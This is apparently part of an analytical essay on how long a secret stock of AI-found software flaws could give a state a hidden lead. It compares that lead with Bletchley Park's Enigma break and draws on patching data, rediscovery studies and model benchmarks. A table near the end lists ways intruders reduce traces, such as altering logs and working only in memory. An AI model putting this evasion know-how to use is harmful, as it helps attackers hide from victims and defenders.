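Repairing a flaw usually takes five steps:

1. **Report.** Whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maker, usually in private, and explains how to reproduce it.
2. **Triage.** The maker checks that the flaw is real and decides how serious it is.
3. **Fix.** A programmer changes the code and tests that the change doesn't break anything else.
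4. **Release.** The maker publishes the new version.
5. **Installation.** Each owner of a computer that runs the software installs the new version, or lets it install itself.

People who find software flaws often set deadlines for fixing them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) gives makers 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using a critical one. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. If a maker doesn't respond within 30 days, Anthropic brings in an outside coordinator. But neither Anthropic nor the coordinator can make an unpaid volunteer write a patch. They can only publish the flaw, and users who learn of it may have no way to fix it.

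In 1939 the Germans knew that somebody had read their messages but didn't know how. A software maker often learns exactly how an attack would work without any sign that one has happened, and that is enough to fix the flaw.

### Repairs by people who suspect nothing

A routine update can end someone's secret use of a flaw on every machine that installs the update. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "AI"*, relays a report that Microsoft's monthly update for September 2026 fixed about 972 vulnerabilities, a record, after about 620 in August and 570 in July.

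A programmer can also remove a flaw while rewriting old code for some other reason. Chainguard, which sells maintained versions of open-source software, describes many such cases in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). It had used AI models to search the versions of programs that organisations were running. The first 50 or so flaws it chose to disclose had all been fixed in the latest versions, in some cases years earlier, but nobody had entered them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Some of the programmers may have recognised the danger and fixed it quietly, but a rewrite would have removed the flaw whether or not they noticed it.

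Bletchley also sometimes lost access through routine changes to tables and codebooks. The German navy changed the tables used to encipher message settings in June and November 1941, and the second change deprived the codebreakers of one of their main shortcuts until January. When a new edition of the weather codebook came into force on 10 March 1943, they warned the Admiralty that they might lose access for months. They regained it in nine days, thanks to a second codebook from U-559. In each case the basic machine stayed in service with the same weaknesses, so Bletchley could look for another way in. A software fix often removes the weakness itself, so an attacker who relied on it needs a different flaw. In this respect, an AI lead built on a stock of flaws is more fragile than the Enigma break was.

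### How many reported flaws get fixed?

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The figures for May come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026), and those for November come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
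| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share known to be patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch almost tripled. The share was low in May partly because most maintainers were still within their 90 days. That doesn't explain the November figures, because even if all 629 patches had been for flaws on the May list, about 60% of that list would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

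Some of the entries, however, need no patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, and it warns that these may include false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November total already excludes the duplicates the company had identified. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic can miss those fixes. The share of real flaws that have been fixed is therefore probably higher than 12.4%, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

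Outsiders distrusted the early figures. Schneier on Security complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". The security company VulnCheck found only 27 fixed flaws listed nearly three weeks after the dashboard's launch, although Anthropic claimed 88 public advisories. Anthropic doesn't name a project until the flaw's disclosure window closes, which may explain some of the difference.

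In May, Anthropic also reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, much less time than the dashboard suggests. But only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then had been patched. An average based on finished repairs leaves out flaws still waiting, so two weeks is probably how long a repair takes once a maintainer starts work on it. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

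Companies have patched their own code much faster than maintainers have patched open-source code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released its code-scanning product, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, about three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies controlling their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Someone secretly using flaws in Windows should therefore expect to lose them sooner than someone using flaws in a small library with one overworked maintainer.

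### From a released fix to an installed one

Anthropic's list counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, so the flaw may still be open on many computers that don't have the fix yet. Slow installation is an old problem. The SQL Slammer worm spread six months after Microsoft released a patch for the database flaw it exploited.

The delay is worse because much of the software in use is old. Chainguard says that a large share of the flaws the models find affect only old versions, and that most organisations run old versions. These organisations often can't get a separate patch, because the project has since rewritten the code and will tell them to upgrade. Chainguard has an interest in saying this, since it sells a remedy. But flaws that were fixed years ago keep turning up in working systems, which is hard to explain unless many owners never upgraded.

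How quickly a patch takes effect depends largely on the kind of system. A company that runs its own web service can repair it for every customer at once, and browsers and phones mostly update themselves. Hospitals and factories may have to test an update first, or wait until they can switch a machine off. Some network equipment never gets another update because its maker has stopped supporting it or gone out of business, so its flaws remain until somebody replaces it. In one respect, the German navy did better than the owners of these slower systems, because it got every submarine on the network to change ciphers on the same day.

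### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, uses a queueing model to work out what happens when discovery speeds up and repair doesn't. It describes an organisation's computers, but the same reasoning works for one program. *U* is the number of flaws that nobody has found, and *B* is the backlog of flaws that people have found but not yet fixed. They change over time like this:

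d*U*/d*t* = η − *k*λ*U* − χ

d*B*/d*t* = θ*k*λ*U* − *r*

New code adds η flaws a month. Ordinary searching finds a fraction λ of the *U* undiscovered flaws each month, and AI makes the search *k* times as fast. Rewrites remove χ flaws before anyone finds them. Of the flaws people find, a fraction θ need fixing, and programmers fix *r* a month, up to a maximum of μ. The backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed grows whenever θ*k*λ*U* is greater than μ.

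Suppose that a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, that new code adds 20 a month, and that ordinary searching finds 2% of the undiscovered flaws each month. Suppose also that every flaw needs fixing and that rewriting code removes none. People then find 20 flaws a month, and programmers who can fix 25 a month will keep up easily.

If AI now makes the search five times as fast, discoveries jump to 100 a month and the backlog starts growing by 75 a month. Discoveries eventually fall back towards 20 a month as fewer undiscovered flaws remain, because in the long run people can't find flaws faster than new code adds them. But by then the programmers have a large backlog and can fix only about five more flaws a month than are being found. The backlog peaks at about 610 after 28 months and takes more than 13 years to clear. If they could fix 50 a month instead of 25, it would peak at about 205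 after ten months and clear in two years.

The fivefold increase in discovery makes little difference at first to a party secretly using one of the original 1,000 flaws. Programmers used to fix 20 of the 1,000 each month and now fix 25. If they choose which to fix at random, the flaw's chance of being fixed in a given month rises from 2% to 2.5%. Doubling the programmers' capacity would raise it to 5%. If everyone finds flaws quickly but fixes them slowly, a secret stock is therefore in less danger than one would expect from the number of discoveries.

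Programmers try to fix the most serious flaws first, and those are often the ones an attacker would want to keep. In Faghani's model, however, serious flaws get stuck behind trivial ones when more reports arrive than staff can assess. The backlog also gives thieves a new target, since anyone who gets into a software maker's list of unfixed flaws gains a supply of them to exploit. A spy agency could use such a list to replace some of the flaws it had lost to repairs, but so could its rivals.

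Faghani tested the model on simulated networks of 260 computer systems, with AI speeding up discovery by up to ten times. Faghani claims in the abstract that, in networks with a few highly connected hubs, limiting the connections between systems can contain an attack better than faster repair. The published results for one such network, with discovery eight times as fast, show the opposite. Doubling repair capacity lowered the risk score to 0.66, while weakening the connections by 60% left it at 0.83. These numbers depend on assumptions about how attacks spread, and Faghani did not fit those assumptions to data from real organisations. But a backlog grows when work arrives faster than people can do it, regardless of those assumptions.

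### Patches and rumours as clues

Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They compare the old version of the program with the new one, see which lines changed and work out what the old code allowed. Skilled people have long done this by hand. Schneier wrote in September that AI models are good at it too, and that attackers will now have working exploits as soon as an update comes out.

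In Faghani's formula, a system is exposed for the time its owner takes to repair it minus the time an attacker needs to write an exploit. If an owner takes 45 days to install a patch and an attacker needs 30 days to work out an exploit from it, the system is exposed for 15 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to three days, the exposure grows to 42 days. Anthropic's 45-day delay in publishing technical details also gives less protection when a model can recover those details from the patch.

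AI agents may be able to find an exploit with even less information. Schneier quotes a developer whose agents found one when he told them only roughly what the flaw was about. The developer said he could have been using it well before the public patch came out. Schneier also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who took this to mean that open-source projects can no longer rely on their usual practice of discussing a flaw privately until the fix is ready. This is one person's account, and we don't know how often agents fail when given a similar hint. But it fits with Aisle's report that it got smaller models to reproduce Mythos's published findings.

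This is a serious weakness for the holder of a secret flaw. If a software maker hears a rumour that someone is breaking into its mail server, it can set hundreds of agents to search that program and might find the flaw within hours or days. An indiscreet remark by an official could start the search. Anthropic's ledger avoids giving such clues by showing only a date and a fingerprint until the maintainer has been told.

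Patches can also help attackers. A state with a strong model could turn each month's updates into exploits and use them against owners who are slow to install them, without risking exposure of its secret flaws. But anyone else with a similar model could do the same. The state might keep its access to those systems for years, but that access would no longer depend on secret knowledge, and a clumsier intruder using the same flaw could alert the victim.

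### Where patching would end a hidden lead

Patching should shorten a hidden lead most when the target runs current versions of popular software made by a well-staffed company. A flaw in an up-to-date browser may last only until the maker's next scan finds it, plus a few days or weeks to release and install the fix. An attacker can't prevent this by being careful, because the maker can find and fix the flaw without anyone noticing the attack. Keeping access to such a target through one particular flaw for five years would take a lot of luck.

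The lead could last much longer against old industrial equipment or unmaintained software, because a published fix may never reach the target. The holder would mainly worry about other attackers, who can learn of the flaw from a fix for a newer version. Their knowing about it matters less to a state that wants to be able to shut down a power station in a war than to one that wants to read a ministry's mail unnoticed for years.

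Outsiders are unlikely to report flaws in software that only the rival uses, so the rival has to find them itself. A rival with its own strong model could search its software every month even if it suspected nothing, whereas Dönitz had to persuade a naval staff that kept finding Enigma safe.

Nor does a patch remove an intruder who is already inside, and a routine update gives the owner no reason to look for one.

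## How likely is a rival to find the same flaws?

The Poles broke Enigma before the British did, and Britain lost nothing as a result. Several countries can listen to the same radio traffic without interfering with each other, and a country that has broken its enemy's cipher has a strong reason to keep that secret. Another codebreaker's success would have ended Britain's access only if the Germans had learned of it.

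What the second finder does matters more with a software flaw. A researcher who reports the flaw to its maker can end everyone's secret use of it. A spy agency may say nothing, which lets the first holder keep using the flaw but leaves the holder's own country exposed to that agency. A rival government might also block the flaw on its own computers without telling the maker, and the first holder would then lose the target it cared about most.

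People often report the flaws they find, because software companies pay outsiders for reports through schemes called bug bounties and the finder usually gets public credit. Rediscovery therefore makes a stock of flaws easier to lose than a cipher break, and how much easier depends on how often different people find the same flaw.

### Secret discoveries in cryptography

Outsiders have repeated secret work in cryptography too, though it usually took them years.

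| Discovery | Made in secret | Made again in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970, James Ellis | 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman | 6 years |
| A practical method based on prime numbers | 1973, Clifford Cocks | 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | 1974, Malcolm Williamson | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 2 years |
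| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974, IBM | 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir | 16 years |

The first three came from GCHQ, the British agency that succeeded Bletchley Park. In an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver must already share a secret key. Ellis argued that they could do without one if the receiver had two keys, a public one that locks messages and a private one that unlocks them. Cocks found a way to do this that relies on how hard it is to find two large primes from their product. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman later found essentially the same method, now called RSA. Williamson's method lets two people agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send.

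GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret until 1997, up to 27 years after the work was done, but outside researchers came up with the same ideas after only two to six years. The shorter period is the relevant one for a hidden AI lead.

Differential cryptanalysis is closer to what Bletchley did, because it is a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker gets many pairs of messages enciphered, where the two messages in each pair differ in a chosen way, and compares the results. Some differences between the results appear more often than chance would produce, and this pattern reveals parts of the key. IBM's designers knew of the method while they were working on DES, which the US government adopted as a standard in 1977. They strengthened DES against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method secret. Biham and Shamir noticed that DES resisted their attack unusually well,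 and in 1994 Don Coppersmith of the IBM team confirmed that IBM had designed it to do so.

Four gaps are too few to give a reliable average, and they leave out any secret method that nobody outside has found yet. But they show that a small group can stay ahead for years on a hard idea, even when capable people are working in the same field.

### How long did a secret stock last before AI?

The best evidence comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), the RAND report behind the 5.7% figure. Ablon and Bogart studied the records of BUSBY, their name for a private group that found flaws and wrote exploits for them. They used the group as a stand-in for a government's hackers. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and by the end outsiders had found and disclosed about 40% of the flaws.

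Ablon and Bogart estimated a yearly rate by assuming that BUSBY cleared out its stock every 365 days, discarding any flaws that outsiders had disclosed. The median share lost per year was 5.76%.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long an exploit lasted, using 127 with suitable dates. Many of these were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. They therefore used methods that medical researchers apply when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. An exploit that was still secret after three years, for example, counted as having lasted at least three. The estimated mean life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. Half lasted no more than about 5.1 years. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted over nine and a half years.

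These two results don't fit together. If a stock loses a share *p* of its flaws each year, the time until half are gone is

T½ = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.057 this gives 11.8 years, more than twice the 5.1 years that Ablon and Bogart found. A mean life of 6.9 years, if the risk is constant, corresponds to a yearly loss of

*p* = 1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 0.135

That is 13.5% a year and a half-life of 4.8 years, which agrees well with their survival curve.

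The median is probably much of the reason. Suppose a stock loses 2%, 4%, 7% and 25% of its flaws in four successive years. The median is 5.5%, but the average is 9.5%, because the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst year was. BUSBY's losses varied a great deal from year to year. When Ablon and Bogart cut the period to 30 days, the median fell to zero, although BUSBY was certainly losing flaws. The group also had only a few months to lose any flaws it found late in a year.

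The 100-flaw example used 5.7% a year, which made the stock look more durable than RAND's own data suggest. At 13.5% a year, about 48 of the 100 flaws would remain after five years, instead of 75. A chain of three particular flaws would have an 11% chance of still working, instead of 41%. With three interchangeable flaws for each link, the chance of at least one working chain would be 64%, instead of 95%. Spares would still help a lot, but there would be a 36% chance of having no working chain after five years.

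Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, thought RAND's estimate of zero-day lifetimes was far too long. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, he put the average nearer to one year, with a range from one month to three years. The few flaws that BUSBY had bought from others lasted 1.4 years on average, close to his figure, perhaps because more people know about a flaw that is for sale.

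Ablon and Bogart looked for features that would predict how long a flaw would last. They compared types of flaw, platforms, and open and closed source code, and found no statistically significant difference in lifespan. They had so few exploits that they could have missed a moderate difference, but the holder of a similar stock would have had little idea which of its flaws would last.

### How often did two people report the same bug?

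In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public records instead of a private stock. They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities in four products and counted how many had reports from two separate finders. They used only the more serious vulnerabilities and counted each one once, however many people had found it.

| Product | Period | Vulnerabilities | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
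| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Duplicate reports tended to arrive quickly. In both Chrome and Android, over 60% of second reports came within about a month of the first. Only 10 of Chrome's 195 came more than six months later. Some bugs had many duplicate reports, and one had 11.

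These are the revised figures. In the first version of the paper, Herr and his co-authors had counted cases in which one person, or Google's automated testing system, reported the same Chrome bug twice. Removing those cases and adding newly opened records lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

Earlier estimates were lower. Andy Ozment found that Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one finder just under 8% of the time. A 2013 study of Chrome found a rate of 4.6%. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues higher figures, saying that clients received duplicates for 16.9% of their most severe bugs and 28.1% of the next tier. Serious flaws seem less likely than middling ones to be found twice, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone stockpiling serious ones.

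Herr and colleagues took their results as evidence that RAND's 5.7% was too low. Much of the gap disappears if one compares their 12.7% with 13.5% instead. That agreement is partly luck, though, because RAND estimated the chance that a flaw in a private stock becomes public during a year, while Herr and colleagues measured the share of publicly reported flaws that somebody else also reports before the patch comes out.

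The two estimates still differ widely over short periods. RAND's estimate of a flaw's mean life implies that a stock loses about 3.5% of its flaws in 90 days. Herr and colleagues found that 9.5% of Chrome bugs and 20.2% of Android bugs had duplicates reported within three months.

The two studies' results differ partly because they could include different flaws. Herr's data contained only bugs that somebody had found and reported, which are likely to be easier to find than the average secret bug. BUSBY's stock included flaws that nobody else had found in 14 years. Its researchers may also have searched differently, reading code while outsiders relied on automated tests. About 60% of their flaws were in closed-source products, mainly Microsoft's, whereas Herr studied open-source software that attracted many bounty hunters.

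Herr's finders were not always independent either. When a well-known researcher reports a bug in some component, others go and look there.

Other features of the public records make rediscovery look rarer than it is. Once a patch is out, hardly anyone reports the bug again, so few later rediscoveries are counted. OpenSSL's patches could be ready within a week, which may help explain its low rediscovery rate. Records also miss duplicates. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in OpenSSL for years, but OpenSSL's list credits only one.

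### Finds that nobody reports

Neither study could detect someone who found a flaw and kept it secret. If a Chinese agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and used it carefully, RAND's data would still have listed the flaw as secret. In conference slides also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon called the overlap between rival groups "a big unknown" and said that comparing several private stocks would be ideal. Agencies are unlikely to share their stocks for such a comparison.

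The flaws that rival agencies find could overlap more or less than the public figures suggest. Clary notes that agencies with different targets may search in different places, and cites two security specialists, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who saw no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese zero-days overlapped with American ones. Agencies might equally search in the same places, since they all want to get into the same phones and firewalls.

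The Shadow Brokers' theft of NSA tools gave outsiders a rare look at a government's stock of vulnerabilities. Herr and colleagues mention that someone else had already found one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, and the software's maker had patched it. Five flaws are too few to estimate how often others find the same ones, and nobody knows whether the leaked flaws were typical of the NSA's stock.

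If a rival finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, the first holder's access stays in place, just as the Polish break left Britain's access in place. But a second user gives the victim more chances to notice something, and the first holder cannot control how careful that user is.

### Why similar searchers find the same flaws

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally hard to find, and two rivals each find 100 of them independently. On average, 10% of one rival's flaws will also be in the other's stock:

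100 × 100/1,000 = 10 shared flaws

If the program had 10,000 flaws, the two sides would find only one in common. The chance of rediscovery therefore depends heavily on whether flaws are sparse or dense, which is disputed.

The equal-difficulty assumption matters too. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 flaws are easy and 800 are hard, and each rival finds 80 easy ones and 20 hard ones. Each still has 100, but now they share

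80 × 80/200 + 20 × 20/800 = 32 + 0.5 = 32.5 flaws

The overlap has more than tripled, and nearly all of it is in the easy flaws. Rivals still share almost none of the hard ones. But which flaws are easy depends on the searcher. A person who reads code line by line will find different flaws from a program that feeds the code random data. If everyone searches with similar language models, the same flaws will be easy for all of them, and their stocks will overlap more.

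### Ten small models and 95 known flaws

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested how well small or inexpensive models can find flaws that AI had already found. They took 95 vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL, curl and the Apache web server, and gave the code from before the fixes to ten models, all far weaker than the strongest available. Each model reviewed every case eight times, four of them with a short, model-written background briefing on the code. A model scored only if it identified the same faulty code, cause, method of attack and consequences.

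The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws, and the weakest found 38. Together, the ten models found 85. With the briefing, every model found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11.

If all 95 flaws had been equally hard, and the models had succeeded or failed independently, their individual scores imply that the expected number of flaws found by all ten would be about 0.2, and the number missed by all ten about 0.03. The actual counts were 21 and 11. This means that if one model finds a flaw easily, the others are likely to find it too, and that some flaws are beyond this whole class of model.

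The hard flaws were mostly in code written in C, the language of operating systems and much network software. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and only 31% in C. Simecek and colleagues suggest that in web applications the mistake and the attacker's entry point are often in the same file, whereas in C programs the danger builds up over many steps in different places. The C group includes OpenSSL and the Apache server, which are widely used software that a spy agency would want to get into. A stock of flaws in C programs should therefore last longer than the overall result suggests.

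Searching more than once helped, as one pass found on average 68% of the flaws the same model found in four. Using different models also helped. Twelve passes shared among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes by GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128. A rival without the best model can partly compensate by running several weaker ones.

But the test was easier than a real search. Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine, usually one and at most seven, with a median of 911 lines. In a real search, a model has to work out where to look in a project that may have millions of lines. An AI system had also already found these flaws, so the test left out those that AI tends to miss. Details of all 95 flaws were public and may have been in some models' training data. Another AI model judged the answers, and no human checked its judgments.

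The researchers also had an interest in the result, because all of them worked for or with Aisle, which sells an AI scanner and had earlier reproduced Mythos's published findings with smaller models. Aisle's own systems had found all 95 flaws, and the company released the data so that others could check the work. The scores are best read as a measure of what cheap models can do once somebody has pointed them to the right code.

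### Trying to refind Mythos's own flaws

A second test comes closer to the hidden-lead case, because Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had withheld from the public, found the flaws first. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) picked six flaws in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and FFmpeg that they could tie to that model. They again told each model they tested which file or files contained the flaw, and gave it three attempts per flaw, or 18 in all.

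| Flaw | GPT-5.5 | "Claude Opus 4.7" | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD network code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FreeBSD authentication | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Linux futex (locking between programs) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg H.264 video | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg transport stream | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg JPEG-XS video | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
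| Total | 5 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

GPT-5.5 also found the transport-stream flaw once while looking for the JPEG-XS one, since both are in the same file. The middle column may be mislabeled. David and Gervais call the model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Kimi K2 was also a mid-2025 version, so only GPT-5.5's result is much use for judging the models of 2026.

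The FreeBSD flaw was the easiest to see. The program copied data into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit, and the attacker could choose the data's length. All three models missed the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw even though they had the right file open, and flagged other parts of the network code instead. To find it, a model had to track how a list of missing data changes as reports arrive in different orders.

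These scores are much lower than those in HoF-Bench, mostly because of differences in the code tested and in how finds were counted. All six flaws were in C code, some in files of several thousand lines. GPT-5.5 found two of the six at least once on the assigned tasks. Counted that way, as Simecek and colleagues did, its score is 33%, against 31% for the typical small model on C code in HoF-Bench. Six flaws are too few for the close match to mean much, but the two results are consistent.

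Three failures would also not be a reason for a well-funded rival to give up. If a model had a 1% chance of finding the OpenBSD flaw in one attempt, there would be a 91% chance that all nine attempts David and Gervais made with three models would fail. A thousand attempts, the number Anthropic ran on OpenBSD, would almost certainly produce at least one success. The rival would still have to recognise it. In 54 attempts, the three models reported 53 suspected flaws, six of which were the intended ones.

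The other 47 could matter too, because some may have been real flaws that nobody had reported. David and Gervais did not establish how many. A rival that searches the same file may find a different flaw, which gives it an attack of its own without affecting the first holder's flaw.

### Duplicate reports in the Linux kernel

Since AI tools spread, software maintainers have often received reports of the same flaw from different people. In May 2026 the Linux kernel project adopted a rule that bugs found with AI should be treated as public. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, argued that different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, so there was little point in keeping each report secret. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to companies, has said that duplicate reports have arrived during embargoes, the periods when those who know of a flaw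 agree to stay silent while someone prepares a patch.

Someone relying on a flaw that public models can find is worse off, because several people may report it within weeks and developers will now discuss the repair openly from the start.

It is much weaker evidence about flaws that only an unreleased model can find. Suppose a secret model has found 1,000 flaws in the kernel, and public models can find 300 of them. Thousands of people with public tools would report those 300 over and over. Seeing so many duplicates, the maintainers might reasonably conclude that AI-found bugs are never secret, even though the other 700 would still be secret.

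The relevant number is how many of the strong model's flaws weaker models can also find, and counting duplicates among users of similar tools doesn't measure that. GPT-5.5's result of two out of six is a direct attempt to measure it, but the sample is tiny. Another hint comes from an unnamed security firm, cited by Anthropic, which reported that one in six of Mythos 5.2's confirmed bugs were found by no other model. If so, other models between them found the remaining five-sixths, and the best model's exclusive share would be fairly small. The claim comes from a company's publicity for its own product, but such publicity is more likely to overstate the exclusive share than to understate it.

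A holder could measure this by running every public model against the programs in which it holds flaws. It could then plan on soon losing any of its flaws that the models find. BUSBY had no such test in 2017. The test would not cover models that rivals were also keeping secret, however, and the holder would have to repeat it with each new release, because how long the remaining flaws stay exclusive depends on how far rival models lag.

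### From yearly losses to a single scan

The older studies describe many people looking in different places and occasionally finding a flaw. Someone holding secret flaws would therefore lose them at a steady rate and could plan for it. A rival with a strong model could search a whole program in days, so the losses might come all at once.

The table compares the two for a stock of 100 flaws. In the last row, the yearly loss is only 5.7%, but after two years somebody scans the same software with a strong model, finds 70% of the remaining flaws and gets those fixed.

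| Losses | Half gone after | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 11.8 years | 75 |
| 13.5% a year | 4.8 years | 48 |
| 20% a year | 3.1 years | 33 |
| 5.7% a year, plus one scan after two years | 2 years | 22 |

A 20% yearly loss, close to the Android figure, would already be serious for anyone hoping to match Britain's five years. The single scan causes a greater loss than five years at that rate, even with the most favourable background rate.

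The 70% overlap is a pessimistic assumption for the holder, since it is about what the best small model scored in HoF-Bench when told where to look. With a 31% overlap, the typical score on C code, about 51 flaws would remain after five years. Slow repairs would also help the holder. If the scan found 70% of the flaws but programmers fixed only half of those, about 48 would remain.

If a rival agency runs the scan and reports nothing, the first holder keeps its 75 flaws, but the rival now knows most of them and may block them on its own computers. The only sign of this would be that some of the first holder's attacks had stopped working.

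A second scan with the same model would probably find fewer of the holder's flaws. In HoF-Bench, repeated passes by one model gave more similar results than they would have if the passes were independent, so a flaw missed by one search is more likely than average to be missed by the next. Most of the 27 or so flaws left right after the scan in the table would be hard to find, and they could last for years until someone searched with a better model or in a different way.

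## Can the victim see a flaw being exploited?

A radio signal spreads out from its transmitter, and each receiver picks up a tiny part of it, so a British operator could listen to a German network without changing the signal that the German receivers got. The Germans assumed the enemy was listening and trusted the cipher to keep their messages secret.

An exploit runs on a machine that the victim can examine, so the risk of discovery grows with every new victim. Britain added no such risk by listening to another German network, so in this respect an AI lead is more fragile than a cipher break. Suppose each victim has a 5% chance in a given year of noticing the intrusion and tracing it to the flaw, independently of the others. With 20 victims, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. With 50 victims, it is 92%.

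### Captures at sea and minefields

But Bletchley sometimes needed keys and codebooks that it could not get by listening, and British forces took them in ways the Germans could have noticed. In March 1941, a raiding force in the Lofoten Islands, in occupied Norway, seized key tables from an armed trawler. The navy then targeted German weather ships in the North Atlantic, because they carried Enigma keys and were poorly defended. It captured papers from the *München* in May and the *Lauenburg* in June. Also in May, a boarding party took a cipher machine and codebooks from the submarine U-110 after its crew abandoned it.

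Each capture was risky because the German navy knew which ships it had lost and roughly what papers they carried. If it had learned that the British had boarded one, it could have changed the keys. British sailors hurried U-110's survivors below deck so they would not see the boarding, and the submarine sank under tow the next day.

The Royal Air Force also laid mines at chosen spots so that German stations would send warnings about them, a practice Bletchley called gardening. Bletchley knew which position the warnings had to mention, and this gave it a crib. The Germans could see the mines, but they had good reason to expect them in a naval war.

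These acts were visible, but they had ordinary military explanations and left no trace on the cipher machines still in use. Bletchley also needed them only occasionally, since one set of captured keys could decrypt weeks of traffic. An intruder who wants fresh documents every week has to stay in the victim's network or keep coming back, and can leave new evidence each time.

### What an intruder can leave behind

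The first trace of an exploit is often a failed attempt. An exploit built on a wrong assumption about how a program has arranged its memory may crash the program, and the operating system may save a report of what the program was doing at the time. An engineer who investigates the report can sometimes trace the crash to the flaw. A successful exploit can still leave other traces.

| Trace | How it arises | How an intruder can reduce it |
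|---|---|---|
| Crash or failed attempt | The exploit misfires, or the target runs an unexpected version | Rehearse on a private copy of the software |
| Log entry | The system records connections, logins and commands | Log in with a real user's password, or alter the log |
| Unusual traffic | Stolen files and the intruder's commands cross the network | Send little at a time and imitate normal use |
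| Changed file | The intruder alters a program or a setting | Work only in the computer's memory |
| Installed tool | The intruder wants a way back in | Use administration tools that are already there |

These precautions have drawbacks. Deleting log entries can leave a suspicious gap, and the intruder may not be able to delete copies that the victim has already sent to another machine. A program that exists only in memory may disappear when the computer restarts.

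Many victims would miss even a careless intruder, because they keep few records or don't read them. The problem is worst on edge devices, such as routers, firewalls and the gateways staff use to connect from home. These devices typically lack standard monitoring software and have little storage, according to *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026). Investigators who suspect a break-in on one of them may find too little evidence to confirm it.

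Some intruders use a router's own packet-capture function to copy data and passwords passing through it. This comes close to what Bletchley's operators did, except that the intruders have to break into the router first.

The victim can also discover an intruder without learning how it got in. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, a program that attackers install on network devices to keep their access. Some attackers stayed for nearly 400 days, but many organisations delete their logs after 90, so the record of the break-in can be gone long before the victim finds the intruder. The victim can then remove the intruder without finding the flaw, which the attackers may use on somebody else. Poor record-keeping therefore makes a stock of flaws last longer than one would expect from the number of intrusions discovered.

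### How long do intruders go unnoticed?

Older research suggests that attackers could use a zero-day for months before anyone found out. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites an average duration of 312 days for a zero-day attack. If the risk of discovery is the same every day, such an attack has a 31% chance of lasting a year and about a 0.3% chance of lasting five.

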